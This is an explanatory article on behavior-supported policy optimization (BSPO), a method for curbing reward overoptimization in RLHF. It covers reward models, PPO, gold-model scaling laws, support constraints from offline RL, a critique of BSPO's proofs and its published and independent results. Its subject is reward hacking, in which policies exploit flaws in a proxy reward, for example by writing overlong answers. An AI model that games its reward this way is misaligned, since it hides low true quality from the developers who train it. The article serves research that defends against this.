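# Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) against reward overoptimization in RLHF

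## Why optimizing a learned reward goes wrong

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) is a method for training large language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Because the predictions are imperfect, the answers get worse if training goes on long enough, even as their scores keep rising. This is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed BSPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* to address one cause of the problem, which is that the second model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything in its training data.

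### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF usually starts from a language model already trained on human-written answers. Developers then train it on human preferences because, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l.

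A reward model turns these choices into numbers. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single score, R(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which widens the score gap between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Because the loss depends only on this gap, adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

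The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained is called the policy, written π. It gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward model gives only one score, at the end of a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to that score.

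### Text generation as a series of decisions

Dai and colleagues model text generation as a token-level decision process. The state s is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because appending a to s always gives the same longer text s′. The reward r(s, a) is zero for every token except the last, which receives R(x, y). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

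Reinforcement learning then needs three quantities:

- V^π(s), the value of a state: the discounted reward to expect if the policy continues from the partial response s.
- Q^π(s, a), the value of a token: the same expectation if the next token is a and the policy continues from there.
- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage: how much better a is than the policy's average choice at that point.

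If a half-written answer has a value of 1.0 and one candidate token has a value of 1.6, that token's advantage is 0.6, and training should make the token more likely.

Values at neighboring positions have to agree with each other, because a token is worth its immediate reward plus whatever follows. The Bellman operator, written 𝒯^π, turns this requirement into a procedure:

(𝒯^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], where π picks a′ in state s′

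When γ is below 1, applying the Bellman operator to any guess for Q multiplies its largest error by at most γ, so repeated applications converge to the true Q^π from any starting point. BSPO changes this operator for tokens that would almost never appear in the reward model's training data.

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses two networks. One is the policy. The other, the critic, estimates V at every position and so supplies the advantages. In each round the current policy π_k writes a batch of responses, and PPO then looks for a new policy π that maximizes the average of

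min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), with ρ = π(a|s) / π_k(a|s)

The ratio ρ measures how much more likely a token has become since the start of the round. Once a good token's ratio passes 1 + ε, the clipped term stops growing, so making the token even more likely brings no further gain in that round. Clipping keeps each step small, but hundreds of small steps can still move the policy far from the starting model. Many developers therefore also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from that model.

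### The gold-model experiment

Checking whether answers really improve during optimization would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the humans. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality of a response. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, preferring whichever response it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, and then optimized policies against the proxies with the KL penalty set to zero. The gold model was used to score the results but not in the optimization.

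The proxy reward went up. The gold reward went up too, reached a peak, and came down again.

Gao and colleagues plotted this against the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model: the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, and a and b for two fitted coefficients, they found for reinforcement learning

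R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The curve for this method was R(d) = d · (a − b d), with its own values of a and b. They chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

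A little calculus shows what the curves imply. With best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The decline is slower, but all the improvement still disappears in the end. (The survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, prints the reinforcement learning curve as a constant plus a multiple of √KL minus a multiple of KL. That is the best-of-n shape, and the original paper does not use it for reinforcement learning.)

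In reinforcement learning, larger proxy reward models made b smaller but left a almost unchanged, so they mainly delayed the decline in true reward rather than making its initial rise steeper. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. True reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

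This was one environment with one family of models, and the gold and proxy models may share blind spots that a human judge would not have. Later work has found the same general pattern and refined it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), which fits the measurements with an R² of 97 to 99%. Under this law, moving past a divergence of about log M gains nothing, and raising that limit by one unit takes about 2.7 times as much data. This explains some of the interest in methods that gain more gold reward from the same divergence.

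### Two ways for a reward model to be wrong

A proxy can misjudge responses of the kind it trained on. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that raised the score, and a response's expected gold reward is its proxy reward times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Because expected gold reward still rises with proxy reward, noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but cannot by itself make gold reward fall.

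Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so either noise broke these assumptions or the reward model failed on unfamiliar responses. They expected the second to be the main cause. As training changes the policy, its responses drift out of the reward model's training distribution, and the link between proxy and gold rewards weakens. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, because no data contradicts this at greater lengths. Such responses are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the reward model's error on them is called extrapolation error.

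Recent accounts treat this drift as the central problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the error depends on the policy being optimized, because each update changes where the reward model must extrapolate. A reward model can therefore score well on held-out preference pairs and still fail later in policy training.

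BSPO addresses only extrapolation error. Dai and colleagues assume the reward model is well trained, which they list as a limitation. If annotators reward flattery, the reward model will score flattery highly on text similar to its training data, and BSPO will not correct that score.

### Staying where the data are

The idea behind BSPO comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try anything new. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, in a simulation of a hopping robot. One agent had collected the data by acting, and the other, which only received it, did much worse in every trial. Even when the data came from an expert, the learner soon drifted into actions the expert would not have taken.

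When an action is missing from the dataset, the learner's estimate of its Q-value is close to a guess and may be too high or too low. Maximization then selects the actions whose values are overestimated. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent free to act would try such an action, get a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't do this.

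In the standard RLHF pipeline, the policy keeps generating new text, but nobody labels it. The reward model's training data therefore stay fixed, and an overrated response receives the same inflated score every time it appears.

One remedy is to keep the policy π close to the data, with either a distance constraint or a support constraint. Both are defined relative to the behavior policy β, the distribution of actions in the data. In BSPO, β is the next-token distribution of the responses in the reward model's training set. A distance constraint keeps π similar to β as a whole. A support constraint only forbids actions with very low probability under β. It requires π(a|s) to be zero wherever β(a|s) is at or below a threshold ε_β, and leaves the policy free to choose among the remaining actions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued for a support constraint in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning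 via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*.

A hypothetical example with three possible next tokens shows the difference. Token A is common in the data but mediocre, and token B is less common but good. Token C is very rare and worthless, but its proxy reward is inflated.

| Token | β | Proxy reward | Gold reward | π with distance penalty (ν = 1) | π with support constraint (ε_β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
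| A | 0.899 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.100 | 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 6 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Average gold reward | | | | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The distance penalty here is ν times the KL divergence from β. The best policy under it multiplies each token's β by e^(reward/ν) and rescales the results to sum to one. Weakening the penalty to ν = 0.5 lets C take 78% of the probability, and average gold reward drops to 0.6. Strengthening it to ν = 2 nearly eliminates C but holds the policy close to the mediocre A, for an average of 1.4. No setting of ν gets above about 1.8, because a single dial has to discourage C and permit B at once. The support constraint removes C and then lets the policy put everything on B. (It relies on the proxy being right about A and B.)

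Levine and colleagues give a starker case, in which the recorded actions are uniformly random. No action would be unfamiliar, yet a tight KL constraint would still force the learned policy to act almost at random. The problem is worse over long sequences, and a written answer has many more steps than the small corridor world they reproduce as an example. In that world, most of the recorded steps go left, but the goal is to the right. A policy that must resemble the data rarely takes enough steps to the right to reach the goal, whereas a policy with only a support constraint goes straight there.

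The support constraint can itself add error by excluding better policies, and how much it adds depends on the threshold ε_β. Kumar and colleagues bound the learner's total error by two terms, one for how far the permitted policies can stray from the data and one for how far the best permitted policy falls short of the best policy overall. Raising ε_β reduces the first term and increases the second. In the table, a threshold of 0.2 would rule out both B and C, leaving the policy only A.

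## How BSPO finds and penalizes unsupported tokens

To apply a support constraint to text, BSPO must identify which tokens the reward model's training responses support. These include responses that annotators rejected, because the reward model learned from both preferred and rejected ones. In the theory, token a is supported after the text s if its probability under the behavior policy, β(a|s), is above zero. Dai and colleagues call a response unsupported if it contains at least one unsupported token.

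Support is separate from quality. If the dataset contains many rude answers that lost their comparisons, rude words are supported, and BSPO relies on the reward model to score them low.

### Estimating β

A language model can estimate which tokens the dataset supports by generalizing from similar contexts. Counting tokens in the dataset would not work because almost every partial response that the policy writes is new. The dataset has no examples of what follows a new partial response, so every next token would count as unsupported.

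Dai and colleagues therefore keep the next-token output layer that reward models normally lack, and put the scoring layer beside it. The resulting network, ScoreLM, outputs a reward R(x, y) for the whole response and a distribution β at every position. Its training minimizes

−E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))] − α · E[log β(a_t | x, a_0, …, a_{t−1})]

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is a next-token loss, which falls as β gives more probability to the tokens that come next in the dataset. The second term's weight, α, is 0.01, so predicting the reward remains the main task. A next-token loss of 1.5, for example, adds only 0.015 to the total, whereas a model that gives two responses the same reward has a preference loss of 0.69. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as standard reward models at all three sizes Dai and colleagues tried. It also adds little computation,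 since PPO has to run the reward model on every response anyway.

The condition β(a|s) > 0 excludes no tokens in a real language model, because the model gives every token a positive probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that this happens because the training loss for a word approaches infinity as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so the model learns to place a little probability on every word. They describe the model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one that fills in the zeros.

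With a threshold of zero, every token would pass and BSPO would reduce to ordinary PPO. Dai and colleagues instead require β(a|s) > ε_β, with ε_β = 0.0001. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is five times the probability each token would have if all were equally likely. Hewitt and colleagues used the same kind of cutoff, called ε-sampling, to decide which tokens a model can generate.

### Whether support predicts reliable scores

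Dai and colleagues expect a single unsupported token to damage the score of the whole response, because every later token builds on it. Hewitt and colleagues give an extreme example, using a model that predicts each word from the previous four based on word counts. When they mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution, the text turned to nonsense as soon as a word came from outside the model's data, because the model had never seen the new context. Neural networks generalize much better than count-based models, so whether one unsupported token spoils a reward score has to be measured.

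Dai and colleagues ran PPO three times with different random seeds and collected every response the policy generated during training. They paired each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked how often the proxy reward model and the gold model ranked the same response higher, where random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| PPO run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses | Gap (points) |
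|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.81 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.31 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.80 |

The proxy's agreement on supported responses was close to its accuracy on held-out preference data, but on unsupported responses it did only somewhat better than chance.

The gap is large and appears in all three runs, but unsupported tokens may not cause all of it. Unsupported responses become more common as training goes on, while the policy also changes in many other ways. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimization to this general drift and proposes retraining the reward model in stages, reweighting the existing data to match the current policy. If the proxy scores all late responses less accurately, unsupported ones would show lower agreement even if their rare tokens did no harm.

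Length could also contribute. PPO's responses grew until they approached the maximum length, and a longer response has more chances to include a rare token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses contain one, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. Early in training, the policy has barely changed, so the two responses in a pair should be close in quality and hard to rank, which probably has the opposite effect. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same stage of training would separate these explanations.

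### The value penalty

BSPO does not block unsupported tokens. It gives them a very low value, and the policy learns to avoid them. Dai and colleagues do this with a behavior-supported Bellman operator:

(𝒯_β^π Q)(s, a) = (𝒯^π Q)(s, a) if β(a|s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

Supported tokens get the standard update. For unsupported tokens, the operator ignores the proxy reward and returns Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. This is the return from receiving r_min at every step forever, so no token can have a lower value. In practice, Dai and colleagues use −15, which is below any value they expect to occur.

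In a hypothetical example, the policy has three possible next tokens, one of which, token C, is unsupported. Each token leads to one finished response, so its ordinary Q-value, ignoring the discount, is the proxy reward of that response.

| Token | π | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Ordinary advantage | Penalized Q | Penalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | +3.1 |
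| B | 0.3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | +4.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | −1 | +4.5 | −15 | −13.9 |

The ordinary value of the state is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.5. Only C is above this average, so standard training makes C more likely, even though it is the worst response by gold reward. With the penalty, the value of the state falls to −1.1, so A and B have positive advantages and C has a very negative one.

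A greedy update puts all the probability on the best token, which is B. Expected proxy reward drops from 3.5 to 3, while expected gold reward rises from 1.05 to 2.5. The result would be the same even if C's proxy reward were 800, because the penalty replaces C's value rather than subtracting from it. By contrast, a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty.

### What the theorems guarantee

Like the ordinary Bellman operator, the new one converges to a single set of values from any starting guess. Each application shrinks the errors for supported tokens. Errors for unsupported tokens disappear after one application because the operator always assigns those tokens Q_min.

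The resulting values, written Q_β^π, equal Q_min for every unsupported token. For a supported token, they lie between Q_min and the ordinary Q^π, because the penalty can only lower the value of what comes later. If the policy never picks an unsupported token, the penalties have zero weight in every average, so Q_β^π equals Q^π for all supported tokens. Dai and colleagues present this as BSPO's main advantage over methods that lower the reward of whole responses, which can also lower accurate scores.

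The theory assumes greedy updates. No unsupported token can have a higher penalized value than a supported one, so after one update the policy selects only supported tokens, if ties are broken in their favor. Every later update raises the expected reward until the policy is the best of those that select only supported tokens.

The proof uses the standard result that a new policy's gain over the old one is proportional to the average advantage of its choices, measured with the old policy's values. When the old policy is supported, supported tokens have the same penalized and ordinary advantages. Greedy choices make the average advantage zero or positive, so the new policy cannot be worse than the old one.

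This guarantee is about proxy reward, so the best supported policy is best only as measured by the proxy. In the accuracy test, the proxy still ranked 24 to 28% of pairs with supported responses differently from the gold model. If B's gold reward in the example were 0 instead of 2.5, BSPO would still choose B, and gold reward would fall.

The guarantee also applies only once the policy is supported. In the written proof, Dai and colleagues claim improvement from the first update, but they replace ordinary advantages with penalized ones, which is valid only for a supported policy. In the example, the first update lowers expected proxy reward from 3.5 to 3, which disproves the claim. They state the result more narrowly in the abstract, as improvement "of the supported policy".

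Until the policy is supported, the penalty also affects supported tokens. Suppose a supported token X leads to the state in the example, and the alternative Y ends the response with a proxy reward of 1. X has a penalized value of −1.1, so the greedy update chooses Y, even though X followed by B would earn 3. In the theory, this mistake lasts one round, because the same update switches the later choice to B. X is then worth 3 in the next round, and the policy returns to it. But PPO learns only from responses the policy generates, so the correction could be slow if X has become rare by then.

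Real training never fully meets the theorem's conditions. The critic only estimates the values, and PPO takes small clipped steps instead of greedy ones. Because the policy is a language model, it also always assigns some probability to unsupported tokens. The resulting bias in the state's value shrinks as these tokens become less likely. In the example, C's penalty lowers the value of the state by 4.6 when C has a probability of 20%, and by 0.23 when it has a probability of 1%.

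### Earlier methods from offline reinforcement learning

Both the threshold and the operator have predecessors in offline reinforcement learning. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (SPOT; Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the allowed actions as those whose probability density under the behavior policy exceeds a threshold ε. Enforcing this in every state would take a huge number of constraints, so SPOT's algorithm uses an average. It adds a penalty to the policy's loss that grows as the chosen actions become less probable under the behavior policy. This penalty has no sharp cut-off, and it also favors common actions over rarer but well-supported ones. BSPO keeps the cut-off and applies it to values.

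The same operator, with the same two cases and the same Q_min, appears in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (SVR) by Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Mao and colleagues also prove nearly the same results about convergence, the resulting values and policy improvement. The BSPO paper cites SPOT but not SVR.

Mao and colleagues prove policy improvement more carefully. Their proof covers only the updates after the first greedy step, and it compares the old and new policies from each state separately. The convergence proof for BSPO instead assumes that the new policy reaches every state with nonzero probability. A greedy policy generates one fixed response to each prompt, so it never reaches most states.

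Mao and colleagues also tested the operator directly, using SVR in a small maze. They recorded 10,000 random moves and deleted every move to the right from one region. Standard policy iteration overestimated the value of the missing moves and performed poorly, while SVR found the best route that the remaining data supported. The learner in that test had accurate rewards and lacked only experience. Dai and colleagues applied the operator to RLHF, where the reward itself is unreliable. They describe BSPO as the first use of value regularization against reward overoptimization, and nothing in the SVR paper contradicts this.

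SVR and BSPO differ most in how they find unsupported actions. For SVR, Mao and colleagues avoided a threshold because it would need an extremely precise density estimate, and density is especially hard to estimate for actions outside the data. They instead penalize actions drawn from a broad distribution u, then subtract the same penalty averaged over the dataset's actions, each weighted by u/β.

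For example, suppose u gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each and the dataset contains only A and B. The first penalty is (p_A + p_B + p_C)/3 and the second is (p_A + p_B)/3, so subtracting the second from the first leaves p_C/3. The method needs β only for actions in the dataset, so it tolerates errors. In the experiments, performance was already high and stable after the behavior model had trained for only 100 steps.

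BSPO needs β for every token the policy writes, including those for which Mao and colleagues considered it hardest to estimate. Dai and colleagues argue that pretrained language models can estimate β because they have seen vast amounts of text and are good at predicting next tokens. Estimating β is also easier for text than for robotics, because a language model outputs a probability for every token in a finite vocabulary.

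A model that predicts text well on average can still misestimate the probability of rare text, which is where the threshold matters. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) measured this error by using one language model as the "true" language, so the exact probability of every sentence was known. Other models trained on a million sentences from that language underestimated the probability of new sentences from it, with worse errors for rarer sentences. They also overestimated the probability of deliberately garbled sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

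The first error would make BSPO penalize good but unusual wording, and the second would make it let broken text through. LeBrun and colleagues used GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, but Dai and colleagues' proxies are also small, ranging from one built on GPT-2-large to one with 2.7 billion parameters. The evidence is still indirect, because it concerns the probabilities of whole sentences, not whether individual tokens fall on the right side of 0.0001.

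### Limits of judging one token at a time

Even with a perfect β, a response can pass the test at every token and still be very unlike the data. If each of its 300 tokens has a probability of 0.001, ten times the threshold, BSPO penalizes none of them, yet the probability of the whole response is 10^−900. A response of the same length whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.3 has a probability of about 10^−157.

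BSPO can similarly fail to penalize excessive length. If a reward model has learned that "longer is better", as in Gao and colleagues' example, a policy could keep adding ordinary sentences. Each token would be plausible given the text before it, even as the response grew longer than anything in the training data.

Dai and colleagues note that the reward model may be unreliable on every response to some unfamiliar prompts. The test does not detect this, because the probabilities in β still add up to one after such a prompt, so some tokens will normally clear the threshold.

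The test can also be too strict. An unusual name or a rare but apt word may have a probability below 0.0001, and BSPO then gives it a value of −15 however good the finished answer is. This is most likely where many continuations are reasonable. Fewer than 10,000 tokens can have a probability above 0.0001 at once, because probabilities add up to one. But Hewitt and colleagues found that a common sampling method keeps more than 10,000 of GPT-2's possible next words after the single word "The". They regard this as a key failure of a fixed threshold.

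Their remedy, η-sampling, lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out. The threshold is the smaller of ε and √ε · e^(−h), where h is the entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how many words are plausible. If 20,000 words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.00005, and BSPO's fixed threshold would reject them all. With ε = 0.0001, η-sampling would lower the threshold to 0.0000005 and keep them all.

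## The training loop and what the experiments found

BSPO differs from ordinary PPO only in the values that the critic learns to predict. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses.
2. ScoreLM scores each finished response. The algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty, ν · log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), from every token's reward, where π₀ is the starting model and the coefficient ν sets the penalty's strength.
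3. An estimator combines the rewards with the critic's values to give each token an advantage.
4. PPO uses these advantages to update the policy.
5. The critic adjusts its value for each partial response to bring it closer to a target.

If a partial response s_t ends in a supported token, the target is the usual r̂_t + γV(s_{t+1}), where r̂_t is the next token's reward from step 2. If s_t ends in an unsupported token, the target is V_min = −15.

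The behavior-supported operator assigns the low value to the token, through Q(s, a), whereas PPO's critic estimates only V. For text, assigning the low value through V is equivalent because transitions are deterministic. Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), so a very low V(s′) makes Q(s, a) very low too. Dai and colleagues prove this equivalence and use V because they consider it more stable.

The −15 penalty affects the policy only through the critic. Step 3 uses the critic from the previous round, which takes the text as input but not β, so it has to learn from examples which tokens are unsupported. Until it does, a new kind of rare token is not penalized. The critic's loss also leaves out the complete response, so an unsupported final token, such as one that ends an answer mid-sentence, never triggers the penalty.

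Dai and colleagues keep the KL penalty because it is compatible with their own penalty, and they say their comparison with a KL-only baseline was fair. But their hyperparameter tables omit ν, so it is unclear how much the KL penalty contributed to BSPO's results. The tables also omit γ and λ, the setting for how strongly the value penalty acts on the policy.

### How much of the penalty reaches the policy

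The estimator in step 3 is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the change in the critic's expectations when the policy adds a token, including any reward for that token:

δ_t = r̂_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

GAE then adds the changes at later tokens, with less weight on more distant ones:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage relies entirely on the critic's value for the next partial response. At λ = 1, the critic's later values cancel out, leaving the rewards the response received minus V(s_t). Settings near 1, such as 0.95, are common because they make the advantage less sensitive to the critic's mistakes.

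The same cancellation weakens BSPO's penalty. Suppose a_t is unsupported and the critic estimates V(s_{t+1}) as −15. That value enters Â_t twice, as +γV(s_{t+1}) in the first term and as −γλV(s_{t+1}) in the second, so its total weight is γ(1 − λ). With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the −15 contributes only −0.75 to Â_t.

In the earlier example, tokens A and B had values of 2 and 3, and the unsupported token C led to a proxy reward of 8. Suppose the response now continues after C with supported tokens and still earns 8, and the critic values those later positions correctly. Ignoring the discount, GAE credits C with (1 − λ) × (−15) + λ × 8 before subtracting V(s_t).

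| λ | Weight on −15 | Value credited to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

At λ = 0.95, C still looks better than A or B. With the example's probabilities, updates make C less likely on average only if λ is below about 0.76. At λ = 1, the penalty changes only V(s_t), which GAE subtracts equally for every token the policy might choose at that point, so apart from the effects of clipping, the penalty doesn't systematically push the policy away from C.

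The penalty is stronger when unsupported tokens come in groups. At λ = 0.95, the first of ten consecutive unsupported tokens has a 40% weight on −15, which reduces its credited value from 8 to about −1.2. A high λ would therefore discourage garbled passages but do little about an isolated rare token.

All of this follows from the published pseudocode, and the code used in the experiments may differ. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they found no public implementation of BSPO when they set out to test it.

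### Tests with a gold model

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues used the gold-model setup. They trained a gold model based on Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset, then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs for training the proxies. The three proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, up to nine times as large as the proxy scoring it.

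The experiments compared BSPO with five baselines: PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, constrained PPO (which keeps the proxy reward near a chosen limit), and two methods that combine the scores of four reward models. One method takes the lowest score, and the other lowers the average when the models disagree.

The proxy reward rose for every method. With BSPO, the gold reward also rose throughout training for all three proxies and ended higher than with any baseline. Most of the baselines overoptimized. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change, so limiting the proxy reward did not guarantee stable quality. Dai and colleagues also compared the final policies with the original Alpaca-7B, using the 2.7-billion-parameter proxy, and BSPO had the highest win rate.

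In the runs that overoptimized, the average number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization set in, but with BSPO it stayed low. BSPO therefore did suppress the tokens it targets. Either enough of the value penalty reached the policy at the λ used in the experiments, or the KL penalty helped suppress them. Like the accuracy test, the count cannot show that rare tokens caused the baselines' decline.

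The support test does not directly restrict response length, so length provides a separate check. PPO and the ensemble that penalizes disagreement both produced answers close to the maximum length, 512 tokens in BSPO's settings. The lowest-score ensemble and PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter answers. BSPO's answers stayed at a moderate length, so the policy did not exploit the lack of a direct length restriction, at least in these runs.

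### Changes to the data and settings

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15% label noise in the training data of the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Every method's gold reward fell, but BSPO still avoided overoptimization and did better than the baselines.

Another experiment used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses, with a proxy reward model of the same size trained on 20,000 relabeled pairs. This proxy was less accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback. Both PPO and the lowest-score ensemble overoptimized earlier than before, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising.

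BSPO was not sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a minimum reward of −10, values of V_min from −10 to −25 gave similar training curves. The support threshold ε_β mattered more. BSPO worked well with thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, but improved more slowly at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold rejected acceptable tokens and the lowest admitted unfamiliar ones. The hundredfold working range makes the method easier to use, because the ideal threshold can't be known in advance.

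### GPT-4o as the judge

Another test replaced the gold model with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's own labels, and it reached 82.9% accuracy on held-out pairs. GPT-4o then compared answers from policies saved at steps 79 and 158. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The starting model's rating was 1178.

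| Method | Elo, step 79 | Elo, step 158 | Win rate against the starting model, step 79 | Win rate against the starting model, step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest-score ensemble | 1202 | 1195 | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method that improved between the two steps. At step 158, its answers beat PPO's 63.1% of the time and the ensemble's 56.8%.

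Dai and colleagues call PPO's decline severe, but the drop in win rate is only four percentage points. With 500 comparisons, the sampling error on each rate would be about two points, so the decline is less certain than BSPO's advantage. GPT-4o's judgments may also resemble the labels in the training data, because its predecessor GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are more consistent than people, and they call for tests in real settings and work on unfamiliar prompts. They tested BSPO with only one reward model at a time. Some developers use several, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and Dai and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

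### An independent test with mixed results

Ono and colleagues tested BSPO as a baseline for their own method, SignCert-PO. They started from Dr.GRPO, a PPO-like algorithm without a critic. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the group's average reward.

The experiments used two tasks: TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm. The policies were open models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy. A gold judge compared the final answers with reference answers. The judge was Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, for the smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, with standard deviations across three random seeds where available.

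| Task and policy | Gold judge | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | Skywork | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 40.4 ± 1.2 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Skywork | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 50.0 (one seed) |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 63.1 (one seed) |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Skywork | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 31.3 (one seed) |
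| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 43.8 (one seed) |

On TL;DR, BSPO clearly beat Dr.GRPO with the smaller policies, and its 78.3% with Qwen2.5 1.5B was the best result of any method compared. With the larger policies, it did much worse than Dr.GRPO. On AlpacaFarm, it scored slightly above Dr.GRPO but below the starting model at both sizes, whereas Dai and colleagues had found steady improvement on data from the same source.

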